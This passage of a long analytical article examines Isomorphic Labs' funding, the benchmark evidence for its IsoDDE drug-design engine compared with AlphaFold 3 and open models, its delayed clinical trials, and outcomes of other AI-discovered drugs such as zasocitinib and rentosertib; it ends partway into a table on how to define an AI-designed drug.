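Based on Sertkaya and colleagues' costs and pass rates, the average programme that starts preclinical testing costs about $39 million by the time it either fails or gets through regulatory review. At that rate, $5 billion would cover about 130 programmes, and about 11 of them would end in an approved drug. That estimate is too high for a company that works largely on cancer, where the chance of success is half the general rate.

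If all of Isomorphic's roughly 20 current programmes entered Phase 1, which is a generous assumption, the trials would cost about $0.8 billion in total at the lower set of costs and $2.3 billion at the higher one, with normal failure rates. Most of that spending would be years away, since Phase 3 is the expensive part and Isomorphic has not yet started Phase 1. In the next two or three years, the preclinical work and first trials of 20 drugs should cost about $380 million at the lower costs, and partners may pay for some of them.

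Isomorphic's existing drug programmes cannot use close to $5 billion soon, especially since the company also raised $2.1 billion in May. Unless it plans to start many more programmes or keep much of the money in reserve for later trials, it will have to spend most of it on models, computing, data and staff.

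## How the drug design engine works and how well it predicts

If most of the Series C is spent on models, data and computing, the results will depend a lot on how good the company's existing engine is. The main public evidence is Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), a 27-page technical report dated 10 February. It contains many test scores but very little about how the engine produces its predictions. *OriDynamics* (2026), a paper on how proteins move, cites a second version of the report, but the scores that circulated in February come from the first.

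### From a sequence to a better molecule

A designer usually begins with the amino acid sequence of the target protein. The designer first looks for a pocket, a hollow in the protein's surface where a small molecule could lodge, then predicts the pose of a candidate molecule, or ligand, meaning its position and orientation in the pocket. From the pose, the designer estimates how tightly the molecule binds, then proposes a change that should improve it and repeats the steps.

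Suppose the predicted pose shows an empty space next to one end of the molecule. Adding a small chemical group there might fill the space and make the molecule bind more tightly. But the bigger molecule might also flip over and sit in the pocket differently, so the designer has to predict the pose again before trusting the new affinity. After many such rounds on a computer, chemists make the few best molecules and measure them. Errors compound across the steps. If finding the pocket, predicting the pose and estimating the affinity each went right 80% of the time, independently, all three would go right only about half the time.

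Docking, the older way to predict a pose, has often held the protein rigid while trying the ligand in many positions. Rigid docking tends to miss induced fits, in which the protein changes shape to accommodate the ligand, and cryptic pockets, which stay hidden until a ligand binds there.

Co-folding models predict the 3D structure of a protein and a ligand together, from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026, *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*). *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes the design shared by AlphaFold 3, the best known of these models, and most of its successors. A large network builds a table with an entry for every pair of parts, such as an amino acid in the protein and an atom in the ligand, and refines it over several passes.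 Each entry encodes how the two parts probably relate in space. A smaller network then starts from random atom positions and shifts them step by step into a structure that fits the table. Different random starts (seeds) give different structures, so researchers often generate 25 and keep the one the model gives the highest confidence score.

Isomorphic has not disclosed how far IsoDDE follows this design. The company calls it a "unified computational drug-design system" and said the February results covered only some of its capabilities: structures, affinities and pockets. None of the main tests covers the last step, proposing a better molecule.

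### The February results

The table gives the main figures from *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, a trade article about the technical report. Higher values are better in every row.

| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | AlphaFold 3 | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, least familiar complexes | Correct poses | 50% | 23.3% | – |
| FoldBench, protein and ligand | Correct poses | 76.0% | 64.9% | – |
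| FoldBench, antibody and antigen | Acceptable or better | 75.6% | 47.9% | – |
| 334 new antibody–antigen complexes | High accuracy (DockQ above 0.8) | 39% | 17% | Boltz-2: 2% |
| Same complexes, CDR-H3 loop | Within 2 ångströms | 70% | 58% | Boltz-2: 43% |
| Affinity, FEP+ 4 | Correlation with experiment | 0.85 | – | FEP+: 0.78 |
| Affinity, OpenFE | Correlation with experiment | 0.73 | – | FEP+: 0.72 |
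| Affinity, CASP16 | Correlation with experiment | 0.75 | – | Next best: 0.65 |
| Pockets, all | Area under precision–recall curve | 0.75 | – | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Pockets, cryptic only | Area under precision–recall curve | 0.17 | – | P2Rank: 0.10 |

IsoDDE ranked first in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. The first row drew the most attention, probably rightly.

### Why the least familiar complexes matter

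AlphaFold 3 learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models had learned how molecules bind or had mostly memorised examples. It introduces a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, built from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that entered the archive after 30 September 2021, when the models' training data ended.

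Laboratories keep publishing slight variations on old structures, so a structure with a late release date may not be new. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore scored each complex by its similarity to the closest one in the training data. They multiplied the share of the pocket that the two complexes have in common by how much their ligands overlap in shape and chemistry. If half the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 40%, the similarity is 20 out of 100. The hardest group, or bin, contains complexes that score 20 or less.

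A prediction counts as correct if it passes two checks. The ligand's atoms must lie within 2 ångströms of their true positions on average, measured by root-mean-square deviation (a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long). The distances between ligand and protein must also score above 0.8 out of 1 for how closely they match the experiment.

All four models became steadily less accurate as the complexes became less familiar. Two comparisons suggest that this was because the models relied on memorized training examples. Škrinjar and colleagues found that copying the ligand's pose from the closest training example worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes. Conventional docking, given the protein's true shape, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the physics does not make the unfamiliar ones harder to predict.

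This is a serious weakness in a tool for drug design, where the aim is to find new molecules. Average scores hide it because about 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses, and 87% of the complexes in the older PoseBusters benchmark, have a similarity above 50. A model can therefore score well on either by memorising its training data. More data of the same kind did not obviously help. Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor and was no better at generalising.

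IsoDDE's 50% on the hardest bin is therefore impressive, but the bin is very small. It contains only 76 of 2,073 complexes in Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a version of the benchmark that leaves out ligands with many close relatives in the training data. Jang and colleagues used 90 ligands from 83 complexes. If Isomorphic also tested 90, IsoDDE got 45 right and AlphaFold 3 got 21. Chance could move IsoDDE's score by about ten percentage points either way. The gap between the two models is still very unlikely to be luck, and according to the trade article, it was statistically significant for several versions of the dataset.

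The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. When Jang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on the same bin, it scored 28.9% (26 of 90 ligands). Small differences in set-up can easily change a few results, and here a difference of five ligands is enough to turn "more than doubles" into about 1.7 times.

The trade article is only partly right to describe the result as better accuracy on "novel targets". Škrinjar and colleagues found that the models usually located the right pocket and got the protein's shape roughly right, even for unfamiliar complexes. The models had trouble mainly with new poses in familiar pockets. The hardest bin includes both new pockets and new poses, and the overall score does not separate them.

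#### Proteins that change shape

Isomorphic also published cases in which the protein moves. In one example from the hardest bin, an inhibitor sits in a cryptic pocket where two copies of a protein called NKG2D meet. IsoDDE predicted the structure correctly, but AlphaFold 3 did not.

Other co-folding models are poor at predicting rare changes in a protein's shape. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on ligands of a coronavirus protein, using structures solved after the models' training data ended. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their experimental positions. But a reviewer of a later version, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, named the models' failure to capture rare changes in the protein's shape as the major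 limitation. It would be a real advance if IsoDDE could predict such changes reliably, but a few well-chosen examples cannot establish how often it does.

#### Knowing which half to trust

When a model has a 50% success rate, a chemist working on a new target cannot look up which of its poses are correct. Broster and colleagues found that confidence scores were poor at identifying the correct poses in the seven co-folding models they examined. For about three-quarters of the complexes, the 25 predictions were either all right or all wrong, so it made no difference which one a user picked. For the rest, picking the prediction with the highest confidence gave a correct pose 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random.

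Broster and colleagues had more success by simply checking whether a model's 25 predictions agreed with one another. When the predictions clustered tightly, they were usually right. The seven models did not include IsoDDE, which outsiders cannot run, so it is unknown whether its confidence scores are any better.

### Antibodies

An antibody works by binding to a particular molecule, its antigen, and a designer needs to know exactly where the two touch. Isomorphic tested IsoDDE on 334 antibody–antigen complexes that were unlike its training data. The test used DockQ, which rates from 0 to 1 how accurately a model reproduces the surface where two proteins meet. A score of at least 0.23 is acceptable, and at least 0.8 is highly accurate.

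At the 0.8 threshold, IsoDDE got about 130 complexes right, AlphaFold 3 about 57 and Boltz-2 about seven. IsoDDE's score was 2.3 times AlphaFold 3's and 19.8 times Boltz-2's. The second ratio is so large mostly because Boltz-2 got so few right, and three more successes for Boltz-2 would have cut it to about 13. The choice of threshold also matters, because on FoldBench, where an acceptable structure is enough, IsoDDE's score was only 1.6 times AlphaFold 3's.

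IsoDDE also beat AlphaFold 3 on the CDR-H3 loop, the most variable part of an antibody and the hardest to predict, but by a smaller margin, 70% to 58%.

More computing improved these results considerably. With 1,000 seeds for each complex, IsoDDE reached high accuracy on 59% of the complexes and got 84% of the loops right. A company with enough chips could run this many seeds for its most important targets. This improvement is one of the clearer reasons why Isomorphic would want to spend Series C money on computing, although predicting the structure of a known antibody correctly still falls short of designing a new antibody that works.

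### How tightly a molecule binds

The standard physics-based way to estimate affinity is free energy perturbation. A computer simulates the protein, the ligand and the surrounding water while gradually turning one ligand into another, and calculates how much the change strengthens or weakens binding. This is slow and normally needs a carefully prepared crystal structure. FEP+ is a widely used commercial version.

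Isomorphic compared IsoDDE with FEP+ by correlation, where 1 means that predictions and measurements rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. On the FEP+ 4 benchmark, IsoDDE has a solid lead, with 0.85 against 0.78. Squared, those figures mean that IsoDDE's predictions account for about 72% of the variation in measured affinity and those of FEP+ for about 61%. On OpenFE, the two are tied, at 0.73 and 0.72. The company's claim to "exceed gold-standard physics-based methods" therefore rests mostly on the FEP+ 4 result. Correlation also misses some errors, since overstating every molecule's binding strength tenfold would not lower a model's score.

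*STORM* (2026), a paper that introduces another affinity model, raises a more basic objection. Isomorphic gave a cutoff date for IsoDDE's training data but did not disclose what the data contained, so a better score may simply reflect better data. The paper leaves IsoDDE out of its comparison for this reason. It also leaves out AQAffinity, a more open model, because AQAffinity was trained on newer versions of two public databases that overlapped with the test data. A trained model may already have seen a test molecule, or a similar one, with its measured affinity, whereas a physics simulation has little opportunity to memorise answers.

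Isomorphic has some evidence that IsoDDE is not just memorising its training examples. According to the trade article, it did about equally well on molecules with low, medium and high chemical similarity to those examples, whereas memorisation would have produced better results on the more similar ones. CASP16 would be a stronger test because its organisers kept the answers from the contestants, but the contest took place in 2024 and IsoDDE's score seems to come from a later run on the same questions.

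IsoDDE achieved these results without a crystal structure. That may matter more than a difference of a few hundredths in correlation, because projects on new targets often have no such structure, which makes free energy perturbation hard to use.

### Finding pockets, and the cereblon example

In the pocket test, IsoDDE used only a protein's amino acid sequence to rank its amino acids by how likely they were to touch a ligand. The score reflects both how many of the top-ranked amino acids belong to a pocket and how many of the pocket amino acids are found, with 1 being perfect. IsoDDE scored 0.75 and P2Rank, a widely used open tool, scored 0.51.

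On cryptic pockets the scores fell to 0.17 and 0.10, with IsoDDE still ahead. A score of 0.17 means that, on average, only about one in six of the amino acids IsoDDE flagged was correct. The announcement's claim that IsoDDE could "accurately identify novel binding pockets" overstates its accuracy on these hidden pockets.

The report's main example was cereblon, a protein that marks other proteins for disposal. Thalidomide and its relatives bind to it and change which proteins it marks, which makes them useful against some blood cancers. Nearly all research had focused on the pocket where thalidomide binds until chemists reported a second one, according to Harvard Office of Technology Development's *unlocking hidden pocket on a billion dollar drug target*. The second pocket is cryptic, meaning that it is hidden until a molecule binds there. *Identification of an allosteric site on the E3 ligase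 adapter cereblon* (2026) describes a molecule called SB-405483 that binds in the second pocket and makes drugs bind more tightly in the first.

IsoDDE identified both pockets from cereblon's sequence. It then placed the thalidomide relative lenalidomide within 0.12 ångströms of its true position and SB-405483 within 0.33, both far less than the length of a chemical bond. The second pocket is a much better test, because scientists have known about the first for years. But Isomorphic ran the test in hindsight. Rizvi and Lander (2025) released a structure with SB-405483 in *DDB1-CRBN with Ikaros(ZF2), SB-405483, and DEG-47* on 19 November 2025, and the discoverers' paper came out on 21 January 2026, less than three weeks before the company's report. If the training data stopped well before then, it did not include the answer, but the people who chose the example could have seen it. The low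 average for cryptic pockets also suggests that cereblon was one of the better cases.

### IsoDDE and newer models

Rivals have published several new co-folding models, but many of the scores come from different tests. *Pearl* (2025), for example, introduced a model that scored 85.9% on Runs N' Poses. This isn't directly comparable with IsoDDE's 50%, because it covers the whole benchmark, including all the familiar complexes, and counts a success if the best of five predictions is within 2 ångströms, without the check on contacts. The fair comparison is with AlphaFold 3 in the same paper. On a slightly stricter version of the test that also required physically plausible poses, Pearl scored 85.2% and AlphaFold 3 scored 74.4%. Walters points out in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that Pearl and an early version of the open model OpenFold3 still struggle with complexes unlike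 their training data.

Jang and colleagues provide the best available comparison of the models that outsiders can run. They gave AlphaFold 3 and three newer models the same inputs and took the most confident of each model's 25 answers. They also built SoupFold, which combines the internal tables of all four. The last two rows are Isomorphic's own figures.

| Model | Runs N' Poses, hardest bin | FoldBench, protein and ligand | FoldBench, antibody and antigen |
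|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 62.7% | 47.7% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 55.3% | 59.4% |
| SoupFold (best version for each test) | 28.9% | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| AlphaFold 3, run by Isomorphic | 23.3% | 64.9% | 47.9% |
| IsoDDE, run by Isomorphic | 50.0% | 76.0% | 75.6% |

The table lists AlphaFold 3 twice, and its two scores differ by roughly four to six points in each column, so smaller gaps between the two groups of rows mean little. IsoDDE's lead over the best single open model is much larger than that in every column. None of the newer models has overtaken AlphaFold 3 on the hardest bin, but SoupFold has closed much of the gap on antibodies.

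OpenDDE's makers say it has reached "IsoDDE-level co-folding accuracy". *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Aureka AI Research, 2026) reported 70.0% on the FoldBench antibody test, fairly close to IsoDDE's 75.6%, but Jang and colleagues got only 59.4% from the same model. OpenDDE trails IsoDDE even on Aureka's own chart of antibody results. The claim does not hold for small molecules. OpenDDE came last of the four on the hardest bin, and Aureka acknowledges that it did not optimise the model for them. Since most of Isomorphic's programmes appear to involve small molecules, OpenDDE is not yet much of a threat to the most important part of the engine.

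OpenDDE shows how quickly an outside group can make progress on antibodies. Aureka trained it for about seven weeks, mostly on 400 chips, and published it in July 2026, five months after Isomorphic's report. Isomorphic has presumably improved IsoDDE since February, but it has not published newer scores on these tests.

### The dispute over secrecy

DeepMind described the AlphaFold models in journal articles and gave other researchers access to them. Isomorphic has done neither with IsoDDE. The reactions in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* mixed admiration with frustration.

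Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". Its predictions for molecules very different from the training data impressed him most. He called making such predictions "the really hard problem" and thought the company must have done something quite new to solve it, but added that "we know nothing of the details".

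Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, said outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from private data, because Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to work with drug companies and perhaps gain access to their unpublished structures. This matters because Runs N' Poses sorts complexes into bins by how far they are from the public archive. If IsoDDE had also trained on private structures, a complex in the hardest bin might closely resemble some of its training data, even if it was unlike anything AlphaFold 3 had trained on, and the 50% would be weaker evidence of generalisation.

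Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2 and now leads the nonprofit Boltz, doubted that private data were essential. His team was still getting large improvements from public data.

Jaderberg replied for Isomorphic that the models behind IsoDDE were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the company had no plans to reveal how they worked. He attributed the results to a combination of computing, data and algorithms, and hoped that the report would "galvanize" other teams. He also said that other versions of IsoDDE, including some for work with partners, drew on different data. Michael Schaarschmidt, the director of machine learning, said that the company's data strategy covered public data, synthetic data and sources it would try to license. It remains unclear from their answers what went into the version that Isomorphic tested.

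Škrinjar and colleagues found that Boltz-2 gained little from more public data, which suggests that IsoDDE needed a new method. But they also think that models memorise partly because they lack varied examples, and that drug companies hold many structures that could help. Based on the published evidence alone, my guess is that a new method and private data both contributed to IsoDDE's performance.

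Isomorphic has a commercial reason to keep its method secret, since other groups came close to matching AlphaFold 3 within two years after DeepMind published it. But the company could allow independent tests of the engine without revealing the method. An outside group could send it sequences and ligands from unpublished structures, then score its predictions against those structures. Isomorphic's pharmaceutical partners have such structures and may well have done this privately.

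### What the tests leave out

Every complex in Runs N' Poses comes from an experiment in which the molecule did bind. A designer with a list of new molecules must first find out which ones bind, and a model can be good at predicting poses but poor at identifying which molecules bind, or the reverse. In the coronavirus study, the reviewer judged co-folding better at predicting the poses of known ligands and ordinary docking better at picking out promising new ones.

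None of the published tests covers toxicity. A molecule that fits its target well may also fit a protein that the heart or liver depends on. IsoDDE could in principle help, since its affinity model can check a candidate against many other human proteins, but some toxic effects come from substances the liver makes as it breaks down a drug, rather than from the drug itself. The February report also has no scores for how a molecule behaves in the body, although Isomorphic says that good drug design needs accurate models of many properties besides structure.

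The tests also start with a chosen target, so they don't measure whether drugs acting on it would help patients. Cereblon was a good example partly because doctors already knew that drugs acting on it help patients with certain cancers, which isn't known for most new targets.

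## The drug programmes and the wait for a first human trial

Hassabis told Bloomberg in November that Isomorphic had more than 20 drug programmes under way. The company has disclosed very little about them. In its Series C announcement, it reported "positive preclinical results" from its own work in oncology and immunology and from work with partners, but gave no data and named no target, molecule or planned trial.

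The figure of 20 is hard to interpret because a company can call something a programme when it has a molecule a few months from its first trial, or when it has only picked a target. Isomorphic also did not say how many of the 20 belong to its partners.

In *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (Nolan, 2025), Colin Murdoch, then president, said that staff in the company's King's Cross office in London were designing cancer drugs with AI. According to *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis focus on mutated proteins that are common in pancreatic, lung and colorectal cancers and have long resisted treatment. That description fits KRAS, a notoriously difficult target, although Lichtenberg does not name it.

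At the industry's usual success rates, 20 programmes would yield an average of 1.6 approved drugs, assuming that all of them reached preclinical testing and that half were for cancer and half for diseases of the immune system. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated the chance of approval from that stage at 4.1% for cancer drugs and 11.9% for immune-disease drugs.

Secrecy is normal at this stage because a rival that learns of a promising target can pursue it too. Many small drug companies still publish their lead targets and present animal data at conferences before a first trial, often because they need to impress investors, but Isomorphic has raised its money largely without doing so.

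### From "by the end of 2025" to no date

Hassabis made the first forecast at Davos in January 2025, saying he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. The later statements in the table come from Nolan, Dina's *Isomorphic Labs in talks to raise $5bn at a $50bn valuation* (2026), and Dina's article on the Series C.

| Date | Speaker | Statement about human trials |
|---|---|---|
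| January 2025 | Hassabis | Hoped to start by the end of 2025 |
| July 2025 | Murdoch | "We're getting very close"; the company was hiring for trials; no date |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Expected the first trials by the end of 2026 |
| 2 November 2026 | Jaderberg | Drug work still preclinical; the company was in its "first innings" |
| 17 November 2026 | Hassabis | Gave no new target; regulatory submissions on track; more to announce in 2027 |

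The first forecast was wrong, and the second probably will be too. In the United States, the FDA has 30 days to object to an application to begin human testing, so a company that files in December normally can't give its first dose before January. Isomorphic may have filed sooner, or in another country, without announcing it. But if a trial had been due to start within six weeks, Hassabis would have had good reason to mention it when he announced the $5 billion round. The company has published no schedule for its submissions, so outsiders can't tell what dates they are on track to meet.

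Isomorphic has not publicly explained the delay, but such delays have many ordinary causes. An animal study may reveal a side effect that takes months to investigate, or a manufacturer may struggle to make a pure enough batch. The chemists may also have dropped a decent candidate because IsoDDE had since found a better one. That must be a constant temptation, since Jaderberg wrote in September that IsoDDE can search for new molecules in days.

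A delay of a year or two is small next to the decade or so that trials take, and it may have been worthwhile if the company used the time to improve the molecule. It is harder to reconcile with what Isomorphic told the UK Parliament, that AI could cut discovery from six years to months. The company is now about five years old and has not yet tested a drug in people. Some of that time went on building the models, so the company's age overstates how long each drug took. Still, designing a molecule quickly does not speed up the laboratory work. "It's humbling when rubber meets the road", Jaderberg told Fortune of the company's experience with real experiments.

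The wait for a first trial also delays licensing income. Murdoch said in 2025 that Isomorphic aimed to license out its own drugs after early-stage trials. A partner would normally pay more for a drug with human safety data than for one with only animal data.

### What preclinical data can prove

In early November, when all of the company's drug work was still preclinical, Dina quoted Jaderberg as saying, "Our hypothesis has been proven". Whether that claim is reasonable depends on which hypothesis he meant.

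To test a drug meant to block a protein that helps a tumour grow, researchers first mix it with the purified protein and measure how tightly it binds. They then add it to tumour cells in a dish to see whether the cells stop dividing, and give it to mice carrying human tumours to see whether the tumours shrink. In other animal studies, they measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, how long it stays there and what dose causes harm. A bad molecule can fail at any of these steps, and a molecule that passes them all is a serious candidate.

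Such results could prove that AI can design molecules with the properties chemists want, but not that the molecules will help patients. Mice carrying human tumours usually lack a normal immune system, and their tumours tend to be more uniform than those of a patient who has had cancer for years. Immunology has a similar problem, because mouse and human immune systems differ in many details.

David Shaywitz, a physician and biotech adviser, argues in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that AI does best when it has plenty of relevant observations, a clear objective and quick, cheap, reliable feedback. Protein structure prediction had all of these, but predicting whether a patient will improve has almost none, because researchers often do not know how laboratory measurements relate to the outcome they care about. A result from one type of cell at one concentration may not hold in other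 cells or at other concentrations, and the same experiment sometimes gives different answers in different laboratories.

Shaywitz also co-wrote a journal article, led by the drug-discovery researcher Andreas Bender, that modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages of development. Improving clinical success, especially around Phase 2, had the most effect. Yet much AI work concentrates on finding molecules that bind, where data are plentiful, and the published tests of IsoDDE have much the same focus.

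Jaderberg's claim is therefore plausible if read narrowly, though outsiders can't check it. It is premature as a claim about what matters to patients, and the best available evidence on that comes from other companies' drugs.

### Zasocitinib, a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib is a daily pill for psoriasis that blocks TYK2, a protein that relays signals in the immune system. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it using software from Schrödinger, which sells FEP+, the physics-based method that Isomorphic compared with IsoDDE. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using physics simulation and machine learning together, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The Japanese drug company Takeda then bought the drug for $4 billion upfront.

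TYK2 is difficult to target because it is closely related to the other Janus kinases, and blocking those can cause side effects. Dermatology Times reported that the software let the designers predict how well a compound would fit the specific pocket in TYK2, instead of relying on trial and error alone. Takeda says the resulting compound is more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the other Janus kinases, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*.

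Takeda ran two large Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib in people with moderate to severe psoriasis. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, against 11% to 13% on placebo. One of the trials enrolled 1,108 people and also compared the drug with apremilast, an older pill sold as Otezla. Zasocitinib worked better than both placebo and apremilast, and the two trials met all 44 of their ranked secondary goals.

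A third trial compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu, a TYK2 blocker that Bristol Myers Squibb launched in 2022. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported that zasocitinib beat Sotyktu on every main and secondary goal. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Patients tolerated the two drugs about equally well.

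This is the most encouraging clinical result for Isomorphic's approach, although Isomorphic was not involved. Both pills act on the same protein in the same disease, but two and a half times as many patients had completely clear skin on the newer one. A likely reason is that zasocitinib always stays above the concentration needed to block TYK2 between doses, a point its designers stressed to Dermatology Times. So a better molecule can make a large difference when the target is already proven. If IsoDDE's predictions are as good as the published tests suggest, Isomorphic could try to design better molecules for other proven targets.

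However, nobody has separated the software's contribution from that of Nimbus's chemists. Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, so Takeda's trials could not test whether computation can choose good targets.

### Rentosertib and Recursion, where AI chose the target or the disease

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a more complete test of AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis even with existing drugs, according to PharmaVoice. Insilico says it used its software to link the disease to a protein called TNIK, then used generative models, which propose new molecules instead of choosing from a list, to design a drug that blocks the protein. A lead investigator said nobody had connected TNIK with fibrosis before.

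Insilico tested rentosertib in a randomised Phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. Over 12 weeks, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer drug development, reports that the drug was well tolerated and had a larger effect at higher doses. This dose pattern makes chance a less likely explanation for the effect.

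The result is promising but uncertain. Insilico divided the patients among placebo and three dosing schedules, which left fewer than 20 in each group, so a few unusually good or bad readings could shift a group's average a lot. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. The Phase 3 trial should show whether the drug works. Insilico gave the first dose in September 2026 and plans to treat about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year, with main results expected in October 2029. Success would be the first strong evidence that AI can find a new target that works in patients.

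The American company Recursion has had more trouble. It looks for diseases that a drug might treat, and some of its best-known candidates are molecules that already existed. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's lead drug, REC-994, showed limited efficacy against cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. Recursion also had a setback with a drug for neurofibromatosis type 2, which causes tumours on nerves. In May 2025 it shelved three drugs to cut costs after merging with Exscientia, another AI drug company, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

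One of the surviving programmes looks better. Recursion licensed REC-4881 from Takeda after using its software to identify the drug as a possible treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which hundreds or thousands of precancerous polyps grow in the bowel. No drug yet exists for the condition. In an ongoing early trial, the median reduction in polyps was 43% over three months, and most patients still had fewer polyps 12 weeks after stopping the drug.

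Several other companies' drugs have stopped early:

- Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, whose target AI had identified, did not get past Phase 1.
- Exscientia ended a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect.
- BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed.
- DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed drugs to enter a trial, had a good safety record in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it anyway, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

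Most of these look like failures of biology or business judgement, although companies often do not explain enough to be sure. They show that a well-made molecule can still fail, but none shows that AI designs bad molecules. Exscientia's case is a useful warning for Isomorphic, because better chemistry could not have saved a drug whose whole class seemed not to work.

### Success rates by phase

*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises a 2024 study in which Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI. They found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with a Phase 1 result, 21 had succeeded. Only ten had a Phase 2 result, and four of those had succeeded.

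The table compares these figures with the newer IQVIA analysis that Roland described and with the general rates given earlier. The last column shows the chance of passing both phases.

| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, 2015–2023 (Jayatunga and colleagues) | 87.5% | 40% | 35% |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, latest three years (IQVIA) | 75% | On a par with peers | – |
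| All drugs, 2000–2018 (Sertkaya and colleagues) | 60.2% | 35.9% | 22% |
| All drugs, 2014–2023 (Citeline) | 47% | 28% | 13% |

Both AI rows show a clear advantage in Phase 1. The Phase 2 evidence is much weaker, because with four successes out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%, or from worse than average to twice the average. IQVIA's sample is newer but also small.

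The pattern again suggests that AI has improved molecules more than the choice of targets, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets it the same way. ProMarket goes further and argues that AI has "largely conquered" the problem of bad molecules but done little about bad biological bets. The second claim seems right, but "largely conquered" is too strong, because a quarter of the AI-enabled programmes in IQVIA's sample still failed Phase 1.

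Even the Phase 1 advantage may be partly due to the choice of projects. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object that most AI programmes work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's breakdown of the IQVIA sample supports this. The largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, and a smaller group used it to find the target. Only a handful did both, as Insilico did.

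If Bender and colleagues are right, the Phase 2 figures are a little disappointing. Drugs for established targets should also do better than average in Phase 2, because there is already some reason to think the target matters. AI-enabled programmes did only as well as their peers, which might mean they lost part of that advantage. Or their peers might have chosen equally safe targets. IQVIA matched companies by size and type, but Roland does not mention matching them by how novel their targets were.

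The data have other weaknesses. Jayatunga and colleagues counted vaccines, repurposed drugs and compounds aimed at AI-discovered targets as well as AI-designed molecules. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" inconsistently and that many of the outcomes were reported by the companies themselves, which have little reason to publicise failures.

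A better Phase 1 rate would still help. If 75% of a company's drugs passed Phase 1 and it matched Citeline's averages after that, 10.6% of the drugs it took into trials would reach the market, compared with 6.7% for the industry. That assumes the extra drugs that survive Phase 1 do as well later as the others, and the steady Phase 2 rate in the IQVIA data suggests that they do. This would improve Isomorphic's odds, but leave it far from the goal Murdoch described to Nolan, which is complete conviction that a drug will work before its human trials begin.

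### Has any regulator approved an AI-designed drug?

Bloomberg noted in its report on the Series C that no regulator had yet approved an AI-designed drug. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), updated in October, also found no full FDA approvals, and AIAIAI.FYI still listed no FDA approval when it last checked its tracker on 18 November. Bloomberg's statement is true under any fairly strict definition of "AI-designed", but not under a looser one. There is no official definition, because the FDA does not classify drugs by whether their developers used AI.

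The two trackers disagree about which drug is furthest along. AIAIAI.FYI names zasocitinib, which the FDA is already reviewing. IntuitionLabs names rentosertib, which has only just started Phase 3, and notes that others dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. The table shows how much the answer depends on the definition of an AI drug.

| What counts as "AI-designed" | Leading example | Status |
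|---|---|---|
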